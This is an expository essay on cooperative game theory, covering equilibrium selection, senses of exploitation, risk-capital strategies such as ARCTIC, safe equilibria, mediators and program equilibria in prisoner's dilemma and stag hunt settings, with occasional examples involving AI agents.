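# Reaching Good Equilibria While Resisting Exploitation: What Coordination Mechanisms Can and Cannot Do

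## What counts as a good equilibrium, and what counts as being exploited

Game theory is the study of situations in which the result for each party depends on what all of them do. Suppose two companies buy the same component from a supplier that gives a discount on large orders, and their purchasing agents try to arrange a joint order. The agents must agree on quantities, a delivery date and who pays for storage, so each has to tell the other how much its company needs and how soon. If both are candid, both companies save money. If one is candid and the other hides its figures, the candid agent's company will probably pay for most of the storage. If both hide their figures, the deal falls through and both companies pay the list price.

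An agent that is ready to cooperate therefore gains with some partners and loses money with others, and it often cannot tell beforehand which kind of partner it has met. Can any strategy, learning rule or set of rules secure the good outcome with a willing partner and also resist an exploiter? The answer depends largely on what "exploited" means. A company that loses money on the joint order has a complaint, and one that saves a little while its partner saves a lot has a different complaint. A rule that prevents the loss can still allow the unequal split.

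### Three games

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. An equilibrium is stable in this sense, but its outcome can be poor. The usual minimum standard for a good outcome is Pareto-optimality, which means that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. A player's security level is the highest average payoff the player can guarantee whatever the others do, choosing at random among actions if that helps.

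Three small games show how these notions come apart. Each pair of numbers gives the payoff of player one, then that of player two.

| Game (first action / second action) | Both choose the first | Only player one chooses the first | Only player two chooses the first | Both choose the second | Security level of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (cooperate / defect) | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
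| Stag hunt (stag / hare) | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| Bach or Stravinsky (Bach / Stravinsky) | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2/3 |

The prisoner's dilemma is a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting although all do better if all cooperate. With the payoffs that are most common in the literature, according to *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, a defector gets 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against another defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a single round, and it is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-optimal. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a designer who asks only for agents to reach equilibrium has chosen mutual defection's total payoff of 2 over mutual cooperation's 6.

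Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, takes the next game from a story in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt stag and also for both to hunt hare, and both hunters prefer the stag. Neither has a reason to cheat, but each may doubt that the other will hunt stag. A hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing, so stag is the better choice only for someone who puts the chance of the other turning up above three in four. Someone who has no idea, and puts it at one half, does better with hare, which makes hare the "risk-dominant" equilibrium.

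*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) defines the two motives as differences in payoff. Greed is what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator instead of cooperating too. Fear is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too. The prisoner's dilemma has a greed of 2 and a fear of 1, and the stag hunt has a greed of −1 and a fear of 3. The purchasing agents could be in either game. If the discount is so large that each agent does best by being candid when the other is candid, they are in a stag hunt and lack only confidence in each other.

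Bach or Stravinsky, which older textbooks call the battle of the sexes, has neither problem. Two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Meeting at either concert is a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, but the friends disagree about which to choose. A game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the players' preferences conflict is a bargaining problem, and it gets harder when the stakes are unequal. The purchasing agents face this problem when both want to sign but each wants the goods in its own company's warehouse. In a third equilibrium, each friend goes to their favourite concert with probability 2/3. Garrido-Merchán calculates that they then end up at different concerts five times in nine and get an average payoff of 2/3 each, which is worse for both than meeting at either concert.

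### Repetition, and too many equilibria

Companies that order parts together usually do so more than once, and in a repeated game an agent can make today's behaviour depend on what the other did yesterday. For example, a player using the grim trigger strategy cooperates until the co-player defects, then defects for good. If each round of the prisoner's dilemma is followed by another with probability γ, two grim-trigger players each expect 3/(1 − γ) in total. A player who defects from the start against grim trigger gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when γ is 1/2 or more. At γ = 0.6, the expected total is 7.5 for cooperating and 6.5 for defecting.

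Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the co-player's previous move. It punishes defection only for as long as the co-player keeps defecting, so it needs a longer horizon to work. Garrido-Merchán shows that a co-player who expects γ = 0.6 does best against tit-for-tat by alternating between defection and cooperation, which yields 7.81, compared with 7.5 from steady cooperation. This advantage disappears at γ = 2/3.

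Mutual defection remains an equilibrium however long the game lasts. Skyrms points out that if the players choose once, at the start, between grim trigger and always defecting, the repeated prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. With the payoffs above and γ = 0.6, two grim-trigger players get 7.5 each and two defectors get 2.5 each, while a grim-trigger player who meets a defector gets 1.5 and the defector 6.5. Each strategy is the best reply to itself, so a player who doubts that the other will choose grim trigger will still defect.

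When players can use the full range of strategies, the repeated game has far more equilibria. By the folk theorem, if two players are patient enough, any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce is the result of some equilibrium, as long as it gives each player more than the security level. The players follow a fixed pattern of moves, and if one of them departs from it, the other holds that player down to the security level for long enough to wipe out the gain. Almost any pattern can work, because each player will keep to a pattern that leaves them better off than the punishment would.

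For the prisoner's dilemma, this means that every feasible pair with both numbers above 1 is an equilibrium payoff. These include 3 each, from steady cooperation, and just above 1 each, from defecting nearly all the time. Garrido-Merchán gives a lopsided example in which one player gets 4.3 and the other 1.01. The players can come close to this if both cooperate in 35 of every 100 rounds and one player always defects in the remaining 65 while the other cooperates. The defector then averages 4.3 per round and the other player 1.05. The disadvantaged player accepts this because the alternative is 1 per round. The pattern is also Pareto-optimal, since no alternative would help one player without hurting the other. Pareto-optimality is therefore necessary for a good equilibrium but not sufficient. Choosing among Pareto-optimal equilibria requires a further standard, such as a welfare function,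 which ranks outcomes for the group by, for example, the highest total or the highest minimum payoff.

Equilibrium selection is the process by which players come to play one equilibrium out of several. It is the main problem once the folk theorem has shown how many equilibria a repeated game can have. We learn very little from hearing that two agents "reached an equilibrium" of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) proves a folk theorem for language models that advise populations of users: the models can sustain payoffs arbitrarily close to any feasible payoffs that leave each of them above its worst case. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) pairs people with an AI player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.8, where grim trigger can sustain cooperation whenever γ is at least 0.35. Cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria, and which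 one the pair plays depends on what each player expects of the other. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) defines cooperation as the process by which a society selects good equilibria and avoids harmful ones. In its hypothetical example, restaurant-booking agents make phantom reservations and restaurants overbook in response, until fully booked restaurants have empty tables even though every agent does its own job well.

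### Four senses of being exploited

The most basic standard is the security level, the payoff a player can guarantee on its own, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and 3 in the stag hunt. By this standard, a player is exploited if its long-run average payoff falls below that level. A company is exploited in this sense if it would have done better by ignoring the other agent. A strategy is epsilon-safe if its expected payoff never falls more than epsilon below the security level.

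A more demanding standard counts a player as exploited when it earns less than its co-player. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) calls a strategy a rival if its long-run payoff is never below the co-player's, whatever the co-player does. This standard suits a head-to-head match, but it is less obviously right for a purchasing agent. A company that saves 40,000 euros on an order has no reason to cancel it just because the other company saves 50,000. The comparison also requires payoffs on a common scale, which symmetric games provide but real negotiations often don't.

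Another standard, based on incentives, is whether a co-player can gain by abandoning cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means averaging more than 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. Murase and Baek call a strategy a partner if it cooperates fully with itself and never lets a co-player average more than that payoff. The best response to a partner is therefore to play the same strategy, so two players using it are in equilibrium. A partner can still score less than its co-player. For example, averages of 1.5 for the partner and 2.5 for the co-player meet this standard, because the co-player would have averaged 3 by cooperating.

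A player can also stay above its security level but get less than a fair share, meaning the part of the joint gain that some impartial principle would give it. The player with 1.05 in the lopsided pattern above is the extreme case. In Bach or Stravinsky, a couple that always goes to Bach leaves the Stravinsky lover with 1, which is above the guaranteed 2/3, but a coin toss that both could see would give each of them 1.5 on average. This sense of exploitation is the hardest to apply because the judgment depends on which principle is used. Here, choosing the highest total or the highest minimum favors neither concert, and each of the two can find an argument for the one they prefer.

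In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a strategy that no co-player can outscore is also protected in two of the other senses. It meets the security standard, because a player can average below 1 only by getting 0 against 5 in more rounds than it gets 5 against 0, which would leave it behind. It also prevents co-players from profiting by defecting on it, because the two averages can't add up to more than 6, so a co-player averaging more than 3 would be ahead. Never being outscored is therefore the strongest of the three protections in this game. The table compares three simple strategies by their long-run averages in play without errors.

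| Strategy | Average with its own copy | Can it fall below the security level of 1? | Can it earn less than the co-player? | Can the co-player profit by abandoning cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | Yes, down to 0 | Yes, 0 against 5 | Yes, 5 instead of 3 |
| Always defect | 1 | No | No | No, the co-player gets at most 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | No | No | No |

Always-defect is never exploited, but it earns only 1 when paired with its own copy. An agent can easily resist exploitation by giving up on cooperation, but it is hard to achieve both.

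Tit-for-tat does both here. To gain 5 points on a tit-for-tat player, a co-player has to defect while tit-for-tat cooperates. Tit-for-tat then defects in the next round. Before the co-player can gain another 5 points, it must cooperate while tit-for-tat defects, which loses it the 5 points it gained. So its lead never exceeds 5 points, however many rounds they play. *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2013) proves more generally that in every symmetric two-player game with two actions, no opponent can outscore tit-for-tat in total by more than the largest payoff difference of a single round. This holds even if the opponent knows exactly what tit-for-tat will do.

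With more than two actions, the guarantee depends on the game. It holds exactly when each action can be assigned a fixed number so that the difference between the players' payoffs always equals the difference between their actions' numbers. Games structured like rock-paper-scissors don't meet this condition. Duersch and colleagues give a three-action example in which an opponent who keeps cycling through the actions indefinitely gains 8 points on tit-for-tat every three rounds.

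Tit-for-tat has limits even in the prisoner's dilemma. It equalises the two players' long-run payoffs, so it "can also never win" against an opponent, as *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy* (2021) puts it. It still won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, because it did well with many partners. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed the data from the first tournament and found that this success depended on the tournament's design, the criterion for winning and the payoff values. More seriously, Murase and Baek note that tit-for-tat is both partner and rival only when nobody makes mistakes. A single accidental defection sets two copies retaliating against each other.

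Tit-for-tat's good results do not carry over to other games either. Suppose the friends in Bach or Stravinsky each choose between insisting on their favourite concert and giving way, and one plays tit-for-tat, answering insistence with insistence. If the other always insists, both get 0 in every round after the first. In this game, keeping level with the co-player in the long run does not protect the tit-for-tat player against loss, because its average payoff still falls well below its security level of 2/3.

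### Why zero-sum reasoning does not carry over

Much of the intuition that a well-trained agent can look after itself comes from games such as chess and two-player poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In these zero-sum games, equilibrium play and safe play are the same. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that any equilibrium strategy guarantees the player's security level, the highest average payoff a player can guarantee against any opponent. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random with equal odds, and a player who does this averages 0 whatever the opponent does.

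The senses of exploitation also largely coincide. In a symmetric zero-sum game, a player falls below the security level of 0 exactly when it earns less than its co-player. The players have no mutual cooperation to abandon and no joint gain to divide.

That makes self-play, in which a program learns by playing copies of itself, a sound way to train for such games. If it reaches an equilibrium, the resulting strategy is safe against new opponents. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) gives a simple game where this safety is lost. Two players get 1 each if they choose the same action, a or b, and 0 otherwise. One program learns in self-play to choose a, and another, trained separately, learns to choose b. Each has learned an equilibrium strategy, but both get 0 when they play each other. MacQueen and Wright define a strategy's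 vulnerability as the drop from its payoff with its training partners to its worst payoff with a given set of new ones. They cite DORA, a self-play program for the board game Diplomacy, which does well against its own copies and poorly against agents that play like people.

Adding a third player can break the guarantee even where payoffs still sum to a constant. In another of their games, two players can each attack the other or a third player, who can either defend or relax. Relaxing is part of an equilibrium in which the first two attack each other. If they both attack the third player instead, a third player who relaxes takes a double loss.

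In the games above, where joint gains are possible, an equilibrium strategy may also fail to guarantee the security level. In the Bach or Stravinsky equilibrium where each friend picks their favourite with probability 2/3, each gets exactly the security level on average. But the same strategy averages only 1/3 against a friend who always picks their own favourite. To guarantee 2/3, a player must pick their favourite with probability 1/3 instead. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma is an exception because defection is both the equilibrium strategy and the safe choice, but mutual defection gives the lowest total payoff.

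The stag hunt illustrates the choice between aiming for a better equilibrium and securing a guaranteed payoff. Hunting stag pays 4 if the partner does the same, which is the better equilibrium, and 0 if the partner hunts hare. Hunting hare pays 3 regardless, so an agent that insists on a guarantee will never get the 4. In *Safe Equilibrium*, Ganzfried (2022) finds neither extreme satisfactory in general, because equilibrium play can yield an arbitrarily low payoff against some opponents, and playing for the guarantee is far too cautious against a reasonable one. Ganzfried's compromise is to assume that the other player tries to minimize the agent's payoff with some fixed probability and otherwise responds sensibly. In the stag hunt, the expected payoff from hunting stag is then four times the probability that the partner is sensible, so an agent should hunt stag as long as it puts the probability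 of a hostile partner at no more than one in four.

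## How much safety a cooperating agent must give up

An agent that insists on its security level will never hunt stag, and it will never make the first cooperative move in a prisoner's dilemma. According to *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021), an agent must give up some of that guarantee to cooperate, because any cooperative move may meet with defection. But in a long interaction, it can achieve nearly full cooperation by giving up very little. This result concerns exploitation in the most basic sense, a payoff below the security level.

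### Why the first cooperative move costs something

Roman and colleagues scale the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma to lie between 0 and 1. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3/4 and mutual defection gives each 1/4, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator 0. The security level is 1/4, and only defection guarantees it. A player who cooperates with probability α against a defector expects (1 − α)/4, which is α/4 below the security level. The co-player might make up for this loss later, but an adversary who always defects never will. A perfectly safe player must therefore defect in the first round.

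Roman and colleagues apply the epsilon-safety limit to the total over all rounds of a repeated game. Whatever the co-player does, the player's expected total may fall at most epsilon (ε) below what constant defection guarantees. They call this amount risk capital, after the sum an investor is willing to lose. With risk capital of 0.01, the player can cooperate in the first round with probability 0.04, since cooperating may lose it 0.25 and 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01. The limit applies only to the expected loss, so the player may still lose the full 0.25 in the one case out of 25 when it cooperates.

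### The idea comes from zero-sum games

McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, introduced epsilon-safe strategies for a different purpose, to profit from an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, random play guarantees an average of 0 against any opponent, even one who always picks rock. To do better, an agent must predict its opponent's moves and depart from random play, but a cleverer opponent can then exploit it. McCracken and Bowling therefore give the agent an allowance for how much it can risk on its prediction, which grows with its expected winnings and shrinks with its losses. A small supplement, which declines over time, gets the allowance started.

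They tested this on 24 prediction programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition, in tournaments where each program played every other competitor 1,000 times. The allowance significantly raised the total scores of 15 programs and significantly lowered none. But their proof of safety holds only in the limit of infinitely many rounds. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm later removed this restriction (Jeary and Turrini, 2023, *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*), although they had earlier conjectured that no algorithm could exploit opponents without risking the security level. Their agent risks only the "gifts" it has received, meaning what an opponent gives away in expectation by playing badly against an equilibrium strategy. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes an agent that computes the exact worst-case loss of each candidate strategy before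 playing it.

*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest guarantee of this kind. In a symmetric zero-sum game, the player's expected loss never exceeds a constant, however long the game lasts, but its winnings against an opponent who keeps playing a weak fixed strategy grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The player starts by mixing a little experimentation into its safe strategy, and doubles the share of experimentation whenever the safe strategy does badly by comparison.

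This method would not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Müller and colleagues measure success against the best fixed strategy for the moves the opponent made. In this game, that strategy is always to defect, because defecting gives a higher payoff against any given move. Cooperating gives a higher payoff only if it changes what the opponent does next, so Roman and colleagues must make an assumption about how the opponent responds.

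### How permitted cooperation grows

They assume a willing but wary partner, who defects in the first round and then responds to how much the player cooperated in the previous round. In each round, the player expects to get the security level plus d times its probability of cooperating in the previous round. In the scaled game, d = 1/2 is a natural choice, because mutual cooperation gives the player 1/2 more than the security level.

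The player can add these expected gains to its risk capital and stake them again. If it cooperates with probability a₁ in round one, a₂ in round two and so on, then in round t it must keep to

aₜ/4 ≤ ε + ½(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₜ₋₂).

The left side is the player's expected loss if the partner defects this round. The right side is the original capital plus the gains so far. A player who always stakes the full amount therefore has aₜ = aₜ₋₁ + 2aₜ₋₂. The coefficient 2 is the ratio of the gain from a responsive partner (1/2) to the loss from a defector (1/4). If cooperation grows by a factor g per round, then g² = g + 2, so g = 2. For a general ratio C, the growth factor is (1 + √(1 + 4C))/2, which is the golden ratio when C = 1.

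With an initial capital of 0.01, the calculation runs as follows.

| Round | Capital available | Permitted probability of cooperating | Expected gain in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.42 |

By round seven the player can cooperate with certainty. If the partner turns hostile then, the player loses 0.25 out of 0.43 and still finishes ahead of constant defection. Because growth is exponential, starting capital 1,000 times smaller would delay full cooperation by only ten rounds, but a player with no starting capital would never reach it, since there would be nothing to multiply.

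Because of the slow start, the player expects to gain 0.84 above the security level over the first seven rounds, compared with 3.5 from mutual cooperation throughout. The shortfall of 2.66 does not grow after that, so it is about 5% of the possible gain in a game of 100 rounds but more than half in a game of ten.

These figures are slightly optimistic. The formula counts the full 0.01 as still available in round two, although the partner defected in round one and the player has already lost it in expectation. If the player instead deducts every stake, and the partner cooperates with exactly the probability the player used in the previous round, the permitted probabilities are 0.04, 0, 0.12, 0, 0.36, 0 and 1. They triple every second round, and full cooperation becomes steady in round nine. The published proof also contains a smaller error. It starts the sequence at ε rather than at ε divided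 by the loss from a defector, which would delay full cooperation by one round in this example. Neither correction changes the conclusion that cooperation grows exponentially from a small stake.

The assumption about the partner matters more. Roman and colleagues assume the partner can see the player's probability of cooperating and rewards even small increases in it. A real partner sees only the move, which in round one is defection 96% of the time. Some partners may also not respond until cooperation reaches a certain level. If a partner ignores any probability below one half, the player needs a capital of 0.125 to get a response, and a stake of 0.01 is lost. The theorem also requires that defection be safe and that mutual cooperation be the best outcome for the group.

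### Experiments with ARCTIC

Roman and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm called ARCTIC. In each round, the agent assumes its co-player is hostile with probability 1 − ε and a reciprocator with probability ε, and plays the best reply to that mixture. It then raises or lowers ε by the difference between its expected payoff and the security level, up to a maximum of 1. The standard version starts with ε at 0, so two error-free copies would defect forever in the prisoner's dilemma. In the first simulations, 5% of moves were random, so an accidental cooperation could raise a player's ε above 0.

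They then trained small neural networks by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and had them play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and of a stag hunt. In this stag hunt, each player gets 1 if both hunt stag, and a player who hunts stag alone gets 0. A player who hunts hare gets 3/4 if the other hunts stag and 1/4 if both hunt hare, so the security level is again 1/4. Over 100 rounds, a player can guarantee 25 in either game, while full cooperation yields 75 in the prisoner's dilemma and 100 in the stag hunt. The last row of the table, added for comparison, is calculated for play without errors.

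| Agent | Prisoner's dilemma, with its own kind | Prisoner's dilemma, against the adversary | Stag hunt, with its own kind | Stag hunt, against the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 25.01 | 25.00 | 99.53 | 0.13 |
| Plainly cooperative agent | 55.21 | 9.89 | 98.66 | 0.34 |
| ARCTIC, initial capital 0 | 34.12 | 24.82 | 27.02 | 24.85 |
| ARCTIC, initial capital 1 | 45.35 | 24.64 | 73.36 | 24.60 |
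| Tit-for-tat (calculated) | 75 | 24.75 | 100 | 24.75 |

ARCTIC was safer than the agents that cooperated freely. In the prisoner's dilemma, the plainly cooperative agent scored 9.89 against the adversary, less than half the guaranteed 25, while ARCTIC stayed within 0.2 points of the guarantee. In the stag hunt, increasing the initial capital from 0 to 1 raised ARCTIC's score with other ARCTIC agents from 27.02 to 73.36 and lowered its score against the adversary by only 0.25 points.

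ARCTIC's results on cooperation are less impressive. When it played the prisoner's dilemma with another ARCTIC agent, it captured 18% of the possible gain above the security level if it started with no capital, and 41% if it started with a capital of 1. The theorem assumes a responsive partner, but here both players were cautious. Roman and colleagues also trained the agents with a response threshold of one half, and two players who each cooperate half the time would average only 50 points.

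ARCTIC's caution also lowered its partners' payoffs. In the stag hunt, two ordinary learners earned 99.53 each, but an ordinary learner paired with ARCTIC earned 78.61, while ARCTIC earned 94.31. The experiments didn't include an opponent that first builds trust and then defects, which would have been a harder test than one that defects from the start.

### Tit-for-tat as a benchmark

In both games, tit-for-tat would beat the version of ARCTIC with an initial capital of 1 on both cooperation and safety, and it needs no training. It cooperates at once, and a co-player who exploits it must make up for that before exploiting it again. Its total therefore never falls more than 0.25 below the guaranteed amount, which makes it epsilon-safe with ε = 0.25. A player who can accept losing a single round has little reason to build up cooperation gradually in these games.

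Risk capital is more useful when one round at full stakes is too much to lose. Two purchasing agents could begin with a small joint order and increase its size as the savings come in, so that neither company risks much more than it has already saved. A reserve of capital can also absorb mistakes. An ARCTIC agent with a large reserve is less likely than tit-for-tat to punish an accidental defection, but the reserve absorbs deliberate defections just as well.

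### Setting the balance by probability

Risk capital limits an agent's expected loss without accounting for how likely the partner is to be hostile. Ganzfried proposes a compromise, called safe equilibrium, that uses this probability, now denoted ε. He proves that every finite game has such an equilibrium for any value of ε. Computing one is in general at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows an efficient method. Small games can still be solved. Ganzfried's exact program solved random two-player games with 20 actions per player in under a second on average, but needed almost eight minutes for three players with five actions each.

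In the game of Chicken, how cautiously a player should act depends on how likely the opponent is to be hostile. Two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each can swerve or go straight. If both swerve, both get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −10. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 0.9. Always swerving gives the best guarantee, a payoff of at least −1. The 0.9 strategy remains part of a safe equilibrium as long as the probability of a hostile opponent is at most 0.1. Above that, the driver should always swerve. In other games, the best strategy at intermediate probabilities can differ from both the Nash strategy and the one with the best guarantee.

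A safe equilibrium does not limit how much an agent can lose. A driver who swerves with probability 0.9 and meets a hostile opponent has an expected payoff of −1.9, almost twice the maximum loss from always swerving. The approach also does not help in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where defection is the best reply whatever the value of ε. It suits games like the stag hunt, where doubt about the partner is the only obstacle to cooperation. In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini combine the two approaches in an agent that weighs its confidence in a prediction and also keeps to a safety margin that limits the risk.

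### Short games, unknown security levels and unequal shares

In a game played only once, an agent has no earlier winnings to risk, so it loses the small-stake advantage of long games. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) calculates the exact tradeoff in matching pennies for an agent with a prediction of its opponent's strategy. The missed opportunity is the payoff the agent forgoes when the prediction is right, and the risk is the most it can forgo when the prediction is wrong. At best, the two add up to 2, so reducing one raises the other by the same amount. An agent that trusts the prediction completely has a missed opportunity of 0 and a risk of 2, while one that plays at random has 1 of each.

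The agent also has to know its security level, and Roman and colleagues concede that this becomes difficult in larger environments. A purchasing agent that can always pay the list price knows what it is guaranteed, but an agent managing a long supply contract may not know how much a hostile partner could cost it. Kuminov and Tennenholtz, in *As Safe As It Gets*, give an efficient algorithm for nearly attaining the security level in an initially unknown game, using only the agent's own actions and payoffs. The algorithm requires an action that resets the game, which few business relationships allow. Jeary and Turrini instead use a lower floor, the worst-case payoff of the agent's own starting strategy, and the agent risks only what it has gained above that. This works in poker games too large to solve, but a starting strategy with a poor worst case gives a weak guarantee.

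Developers of language models may not have even that floor. Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, trained two small models with a penalty for losing to a fixed set of adversarial strategies. In an eight-round prisoner's dilemma, the adversaries' average lead over the Qwen model fell from 5.000 to 1.250, while the Gemma model did not improve. Such scores apply only to the adversaries in the set, and improvements may not last. In a three-card poker game, where lower scores are better, Qwen's score fell from 0.705 to zero partway through training but ended at 0.847.

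A risk budget can serve a player badly even when the player knows its security level and has plenty of time. Suppose it has built up enough capital for one full round and cooperates whenever its capital allows. A co-player can then cooperate in one round, defect in the next two, and keep repeating the pattern. Relative to its security level, the player gains 1/2 in the first round of each cycle and loses 1/4 in each of the other two, so it never breaks its safety limit. It averages 1/4, the same as it could have had by always defecting, while the co-player averages 11/12, more than the 3/4 from mutual cooperation. Roman and colleagues acknowledge that an ARCTIC agent could likewise end up accepting less than its fair share, and leave that problem to future work.

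## Conditional commitments: mediators, contracts and programs that read each other

Building up cooperation gradually keeps the risk small but takes many rounds. An agent that could bind itself to the rule "I cooperate only if you do" would need only one round, because it would defect in that same round if its partner did. A trusted third party, a computer program or an enforceable contract can each make that rule binding.

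### A mediator for the prisoner's dilemma

A mediator acts for the players who delegate to it, by a rule published in advance. It cannot force anyone to delegate, and a player who declines plays the original game. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the theory of such mediators in the 2000s. Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* illustrates the idea with the prisoner's dilemma. If both players delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one delegates, the mediator defects for that player. With the payoffs used so far, the option to delegate adds one row and one column to the payoff table (player one chooses the row, and player one's payoff comes first).

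| | Cooperate | Defect | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Delegate** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Against a player who doesn't delegate, delegating gives the same payoff as defecting, which is 5 if the other player cooperates and 1 if they defect. Against another delegator, delegating yields 3, while defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Delegating is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than any other choice and sometimes better.

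A delegator also never gets less than 1, the security level, or less than its co-player. A co-player who refuses to delegate gets at most 1 instead of 3, and two delegators share the gain equally. So this mediator protects against exploitation in all four senses and still gets willing players to cooperate fully, in one round and with no capital at risk.

The prisoner's dilemma is unusually favourable for a mediator, as Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz show in *Group Dominant Strategies*. The mediator needs to know only who has delegated. In the stag hunt, it must also see what a player who declined to delegate is doing. It can then hunt stag with a stag hunter and hare with a hare hunter, which makes delegating weakly dominant again and guarantees the delegating player a payoff of at least 3.

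In Chicken, where two drivers approach a single-lane bridge, even a mediator that sees everything cannot make delegating dominant. If one driver declines to delegate and goes straight, the other's best reply is to swerve, so a mediator that always plays its client's best reply has to swerve. Either driver can therefore get the top payoff of 1 by going straight without delegating. No outcome gives 1 to both, so the mediator cannot match that payoff for both drivers when both delegate.

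The mediator could instead threaten to go straight against anyone who declines to delegate. Both drivers delegating is then an equilibrium, in which both swerve and get 0. But a delegator who meets a driver determined to go straight gets −10, rather than the −1 they would have got by swerving. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection both punishes a player who refuses to cooperate and is the punisher's safest action. The tradeoff between cooperation and safety returns in games where punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff.

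### Programs that cooperate with their copies

Players don't need a mediator if each can inspect the other's commitment. In a program game, each player submits a computer program, which receives the text of the other player's program and outputs an action. A program equilibrium is an equilibrium of this game.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagines two programmers deciding whether to open their disk space to the public. Each would like the other's space to be open while keeping their own closed, so they face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both then cooperate and get 3 each. A programmer who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change programs.

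This program is perfectly safe, but it cooperates with very few willing partners. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give the example of two charitable funds with $10,000 each. Both value a dollar spent on global warming at 2 units, whichever fund spends it, and a dollar spent on cleaning up their own town at 3. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000 units, and if both clean up, each gets 30,000. A fund that cleans up while the other gives to the climate gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000. If AI systems manage the funds, each system may contain code specific to its own causes. The copy test would then fail and both funds would clean up, although each would get more if both gave to the climate. Even a small rewrite of the code breaks the equilibrium, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program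 Equilibria*.

Copy tests do not guarantee a fair share either. Tennenholtz proves a folk theorem for a single round, showing that suitable copy-testing programs can support any payoffs the players can produce by choosing their actions independently, as long as each player gets at least as much as the others could hold them down to. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player's program could always cooperate with its counterpart while the other's cooperates with probability 0.35. The players then get 1.05 and 4.3, the same lopsided split that the repeated game allows. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai and colleagues, 2007) proves a folk theorem for two-player games with a different model of conditional commitment.

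### Programs that prove or simulate

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz and colleagues (2014) replace the comparison of texts with a proof. Their program cooperates if it can prove, in a formal system of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If the system proves only true statements, the program never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

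When two such programs meet, each seems to need a proof about the other's proof, and so on without end. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, resolves this. Under this theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. If the statement "both programs cooperate" has a proof, both programs find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves the statement, and the programs cooperate. Critch and colleagues later extended the result to programs that only search for proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough.

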